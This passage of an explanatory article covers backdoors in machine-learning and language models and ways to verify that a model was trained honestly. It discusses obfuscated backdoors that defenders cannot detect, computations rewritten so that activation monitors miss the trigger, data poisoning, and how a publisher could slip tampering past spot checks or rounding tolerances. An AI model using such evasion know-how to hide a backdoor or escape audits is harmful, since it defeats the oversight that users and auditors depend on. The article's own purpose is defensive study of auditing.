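After the referee draws x\*, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key still gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing useful about the answer on x\*. The attacker builds f\* from the punctured key, stores the wrong answer for x\* separately, and obfuscates the result.

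The defender can't do much better than guess whether it has f with a random input or f\* with its trigger. The proof uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key but stores the right answer for x\*. This circuit gives the same answers as f on every input, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f\* only in one stored bit, and nobody with the punctured key can efficiently tell whether that bit is right, so the defender can't distinguish those two either.

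The proof uses a function with no learnable pattern, whereas a useful classifier has to follow patterns in the world. A bank with its own records of past loans might notice an odd decision even if it found nothing in the model's code. The defender in the game has no such records and sees only the suspect function's outputs. Theorem 5.5 rules out a universal defence based on the model alone, but not defences that use knowledge of the task.

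### Watching how the model reaches its answer

Defending a decision tree takes much less computation. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes 30 tests to reach applies to only one input in 2^30, or about one in a billion. A backdoor that changes very few answers needs deep leaves like this, so the defender counts the tests and raises an alarm if there are too many.

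Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2^60. The trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 60. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more less than once in a million. The trigger's depth in the backdoored tree is therefore almost always above 30, so flagging inputs that reach depth 30 catches it with hardly any false alarms. This check needs only one run of the tree and no learning.

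Christiano and colleagues call defences of this kind mechanistic, because they depend on how the model computes its answer. A similar idea might work against a plain signature circuit. Its final unit stays at "reject" on every ordinary input, so a user who recorded which units had ever been active could flag the first input that switched that unit to "accept". The user would not need to understand the circuit or forge a signature.

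But a publisher can rewrite a computation so that nothing unusual happens inside it. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that differ on only one input. When the backdoored formula is written in the obvious way, one part is true for only one input in 2^(n−1), where n is the number of input bits. In Read's version, every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time on random inputs, so a monitor that looked for rare combinations would not detect the trigger. The researchers suggest that a defender might first rewrite such formulas into a simpler form, but they know of few mechanistic defences.

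### When a question has many good answers

For a yes-or-no classifier, recognising a trigger is equivalent to correcting its effect. A user who knows that the backdoor reversed an answer can reverse it back, and a user who can work out the original answer can recognise the trigger by comparing that answer with the model's. This equivalence doesn't hold for text. Two models without backdoors may write different but equally good programs, so a difference between the programs is not evidence of a trigger. And a user who knows that a program is bad still doesn't have a good one.

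Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, find a related difference between the two kinds of task. In their setting, the defender trains a model and publishes it with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. An attacker studies both and then sends a batch of inputs. The defence succeeds if the model's answers are mostly right or if the rule flags the batch at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs. Like the user of a backdoored model, the defender faces someone who knows which inputs will make the model fail, even though the publisher here is honest.

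For classification, they prove that every task easy enough to learn has either a defence or an attack that works against every defender. This holds when the winning side has somewhat more than the square of the other side's computing resources. The guarantees are modest. For one choice of settings, either some attack makes every such defender wrong on at least 10% of inputs while changing the flagging rate by at most 1 percentage point, or some defence is wrong on at most 25% of inputs unless the flagging rate changes by 0.005 points.

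For generative tasks, which allow many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct a case in which neither exists once the gap in resources is slightly smaller, but a defender who does extra work after seeing the input can still succeed. In another version of the result, the resource is the number of examples each side can use. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a defender who trains on a million examples and collects about a thousand more after the attack can withstand an attacker with a million, while a defender who only publishes a fixed model loses to an attacker with about a thousand.

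This gives some theoretical support for spending more computation on each prompt, as reasoning models do. But the tasks in the proofs rely on elaborate cryptography and don't resemble ordinary writing or programming. The user also has to trust whatever does the extra computation. In the proofs, the defender does it with its own algorithm and genuine examples of the task. Asking a backdoored model to think for longer gives the user no new source of trustworthy answers, because the publisher may have planted a backdoor that controls the reasoning too.

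## Can a publisher prove that it trained the model honestly?

An auditor who can't find a backdoor in the finished weights could instead check how the publisher produced them. If the publisher proves that every weight follows from agreed starting values, data and code, then the publisher can't have added a signature circuit or strengthened a hidden direction after training, because no training step would account for the change.

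Such a proof has to cover the random numbers too, because the publisher of a backdoored cosine network tampers with nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to close this gap:

- The auditor supplies the random numbers.
- The publisher proves that it sampled them properly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together by tossing coins.

The first works for a bank that orders a classifier. It works less well for a published model, because most users come along after training and would have to trust whoever supplied the random numbers. For the second, the publisher could draw the numbers inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can attest which program it is running. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a training system that keeps its trusted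 randomness in such an environment.

### Tossing a coin with someone you distrust

Manuel Blum described coin tossing between distrustful parties in 1981. A simple version for a publisher and an auditor has four steps:

1. The publisher picks a random string, say 10110010, and publishes only its cryptographic hash.
2. The auditor picks another string, say 01101100, and publishes it.
3. The publisher reveals its string, and anyone can check it against the hash.
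4. Both combine the strings, writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree. The result, 11011110, is the seed for training.

The hash prevents the publisher from changing its string after seeing the auditor's, and it hides the publisher's string until the auditor has chosen. The seed is random if either of them chose at random. Real strings would need about 256 bits, because an auditor could hash every 8-bit string and find the one that matches the publisher's hash. With more participants, everyone publishes a hash before anyone reveals a string, and one honest participant is enough to make the seed random.

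The publisher learns the seed just before it reveals its string, so it could fake a crash and start again if it disliked the result. A rule that treats any failure to reveal as cheating would discourage this. But even a billion restarts would not produce the pattern in the cosine network. For a network of the size Collins and colleagues built, the chance that fairly drawn weights contain it in any direction is far below 1 in 10^2,000.

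A standard program then expands the seed into the billions of starting weights. The auditor runs the same program and compares the results. This check also rules out the collision backdoor, because the publisher can't efficiently find a collision in a fairly drawn matrix. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way for trainers to commit to a seed in advance.

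### Dual EC DRBG

The program that expands the seed must also be trustworthy. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator, Dual EC DRBG, whose published constants made a backdoor possible.

The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together or multiplied by a whole number, but nobody knows an efficient way to work out which number someone multiplied by. The generator also keeps a secret number s. In simplified form, it repeats two steps:

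1. Output most of the digits of the point sQ.
2. Replace s with a number computed from the point sP.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = eQ. They can take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover sQ. Multiplying by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later outputs. Nobody else can feasibly compute e from P and Q.

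Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 led to press reports that the US National Security Agency had planted the backdoor, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

As with the cosine network, someone could hide a secret relation in numbers that outsiders could not practically distinguish from honestly chosen ones. Cryptographers now prefer constants that come from a simple public rule, such as the digits of π, which leaves the designer little choice. A publisher could likewise expand its seed with a widely used cipher agreed on before the coin toss.

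### Re-running parts of the training

Once the starting point is settled, the auditor has to check the training itself. In Proof-of-Learning, a method from 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights during training) and records which data it used between them. The auditor repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer can construct records that pass this check with less work than honest training would take.

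Spot checks work best against tampering spread over many steps. If the auditor repeats a random 1% of steps, a publisher that tampered with 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one that tampered with a single step has a 99% chance.

Repeating a training run honestly doesn't always give exactly the same result. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, but to 101 if the small numbers are added first. Graphics processors don't always add in the same order. *OVIG* (2026) sets a tolerance for these differences based on experiments. A dishonest publisher could then try to hide small changes within the tolerance at every step.

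*Verde* (2025) makes the results match exactly by fixing the order of operations. Two or more providers train the same model. If their results differ, they find the first step where they diverged, then the first operation in that step that gave different results. A referee recomputes only that operation. This works if at least one provider is honest, but someone must pay for the whole training run twice.

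Choi and colleagues audit checkpoints without repeating the training. A model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well, so the auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the publisher declared. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that this doesn't rule out undeclared data. That is a serious weakness here, because a publisher can plant a backdoor by adding a few poisoned examples.

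Liu and Sharma's own system repeats a random 1% of steps during training. It also records a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, so that the publisher can't swap the weights between steps. In their tests, it detected undeclared data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But they spread the undeclared data evenly over training. If a publisher concentrated it in a few steps, the system would presumably be less likely to check any of them.

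The fast version has a more serious limitation. It relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the publisher's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the publisher can't copy or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for their main purpose of making academic results more reliable, but a large company intent on planting a backdoor would have far more resources and a stronger motive to break the program.

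### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A publisher can use a zero-knowledge proof of training to convince an auditor that it carried out a stated calculation, without revealing private inputs such as the data. The auditor does not need to repeat the calculation, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it.

Suppose the publisher claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The auditor picks a random list of numbers x, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with Cx. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing AB directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the check takes about 50 million. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks that also keep the matrices hidden.

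*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends such proofs to the fine-tuning of language models. The proof covers the model's prediction, the gradient calculation and the resulting update. It applies to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A user would learn that the publisher had adapted the model as declared, but not how the original model was trained.

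These proofs are quick to check. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked the final proof for a fine-tuning run in about 0.2 seconds. Producing them takes a lot of computing resources because the publisher has to account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, although the system handles one layer at a time.

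A proof also covers only the statement its designers wrote down. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes existing proofs as starting from the training data and a random seed. To exclude the cosine backdoor, the auditor should insist that the statement also include the seed from the coin toss and the program that expands that seed.

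Some "proofs of training" don't cover the training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a model, the auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on it. This is useful when the weights are secret, but an auditor who has downloaded them can run the test directly. A model with a signature backdoor would pass whether the auditor ran the test or relied on the proof.

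### A proposal for frontier models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed combining proofs with spot checks:

1. Before training, the publisher publishes hashes of the architecture, data and starting weights.
2. During training, its processors hash intermediate results at every step. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines, so the publisher can't invent a training run that never took place.
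3. The auditor picks steps and results at random. The publisher repeats those steps and proves that they match the hashes.

Checking 4,605 random entries of a result will almost certainly detect an error if at least 1% of all entries are wrong. But a backdoor may need a smaller change, and one confined to 0.02% of the entries would escape a single such check about 40% of the time.

The publisher also chooses the starting weights in this design. The first proof confirms only that training began from the weights the publisher committed to, so an auditor worried about tampered randomness would have to add a coin-tossing protocol.

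Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working version would take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that gradients were calculated correctly, which they say nobody has done for even a million weights. They are presumably referring to proofs for the rounded arithmetic that processors use, since the fine-tuning proofs use whole numbers instead.

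The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models.

### How much does verification cost?

The table compares the largest models and the costs reported for the main approaches.

| Approach | Largest model | Cost | What else the auditor relies on |
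|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating 1% of steps (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | An obfuscated program on the publisher's machines |
| Training by several providers (*Verde*) | 1 billion weights | At least double, plus about 60% for exact reproducibility | At least one honest provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion weights, with only a small addition trained | About 1,000 times the original step | Cryptographic assumptions |
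| Proofs with spot checks (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion weights, estimated only | 2% to 10% more for training | An independent device on the network |

The lowest measured overhead for training from scratch is 19%, for a model hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2. The fine-tuning proof covers a larger model, but proving each step at that size takes about 250 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days on one graphics processor.

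Extending such proofs to an entire frontier training run is not currently feasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that doing so would multiply the cost by about 500,000, which would bring a $100 million run to $50 trillion. Their own design has a much lower estimated cost because it checks only samples.

Trusted hardware avoids this overhead but has limited capacity. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, it is typically unsuitable for training the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore proposes training outside the trusted hardware and repeating only selected parts of the training inside it.

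### What a valid proof leaves open

A complete proof with fairly drawn random numbers would rule out the cryptographic backdoors described so far, unless the declared procedure included planting one. It would not rule out poisoned data, because honest training on poisoned documents also produces a valid proof.

An auditor would then have to find the poisoned documents. Liu and Sharma cite 2025 research that found the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. If 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each were enough, they would make up one part in 20 million of a six-trillion-token training set. A publisher could also prove that an agreed filter flags few of its documents, but this helps only if the filter detects the poisoned ones.

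Secrecy makes honest training harder to prove. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the architecture and other details of the procedure private. This makes it more acceptable to companies, but a proof that a publisher followed a secret procedure is weak evidence that the procedure was sound.

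Even if the training procedure is public, someone competent has to judge it, and users of a frontier model rely on the publisher's expertise as well as its computing power. If the declared procedure included a reward program that favoured subtly flawed code, the proof would still confirm that the publisher had followed the procedure.

### What does a fully open release add?

A fully open release includes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 this way in November 2025. Its largest version has 32 billion weights, and its main training set contains about six trillion tokens. Kimi K2's publisher released the weights but not the training data.

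| What the auditor can do | Weights only | Fully open release |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's behaviour and inspect its weights | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for a suspected trigger | No | Yes |
| Check how the starting weights were drawn | No | Yes, if the publisher gives the seed and program |
| Repeat part of the training | No | Yes, within rounding differences |
| Retrain without suspicious documents | No | Yes, at full cost |

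A university could afford to repeat a small part of the training, and different groups could repeat different parts. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of Olmo 3's size on six trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, or 800,000 hours on a modern graphics processor. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the whole run would cost about $2 million, and a thousandth of it would cost about $2,000.

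The training data also help auditors investigate odd behaviour once someone has found it. If a model writes weaker code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, an auditor of a fully open model can look up every document that mentions the company and fine-tune a checkpoint with and without those documents. An auditor who has only the weights can only describe the behaviour.

Publishing the training data and checkpoints is weaker evidence of honest training than a proof made during training. A publisher could leave poisoned documents out of the published data, and an auditor would notice only by rerunning a segment of training that had used them. Publishing a hash of each checkpoint and data batch during training would at least prevent the publisher from rewriting the record later.

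### Does any frontier publisher offer such a proof?

No publisher of a frontier open-weight model is known to offer a proof of honest training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that there was no technical way to check frontier developers' claims about their training runs. Researchers have since demonstrated some methods, but only for fine-tuning or at scales far too small for frontier training.

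Publishers also have commercial reasons to keep their records private, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) observed. But a publisher could choose its random seed by public coin toss, publish hashes of its data and checkpoints during training, and then let an auditor under a confidentiality agreement rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training. These precautions would reveal almost nothing. The hashes would take up little space and make it much harder for the publisher to invent an innocent training history after someone had found a backdoor.
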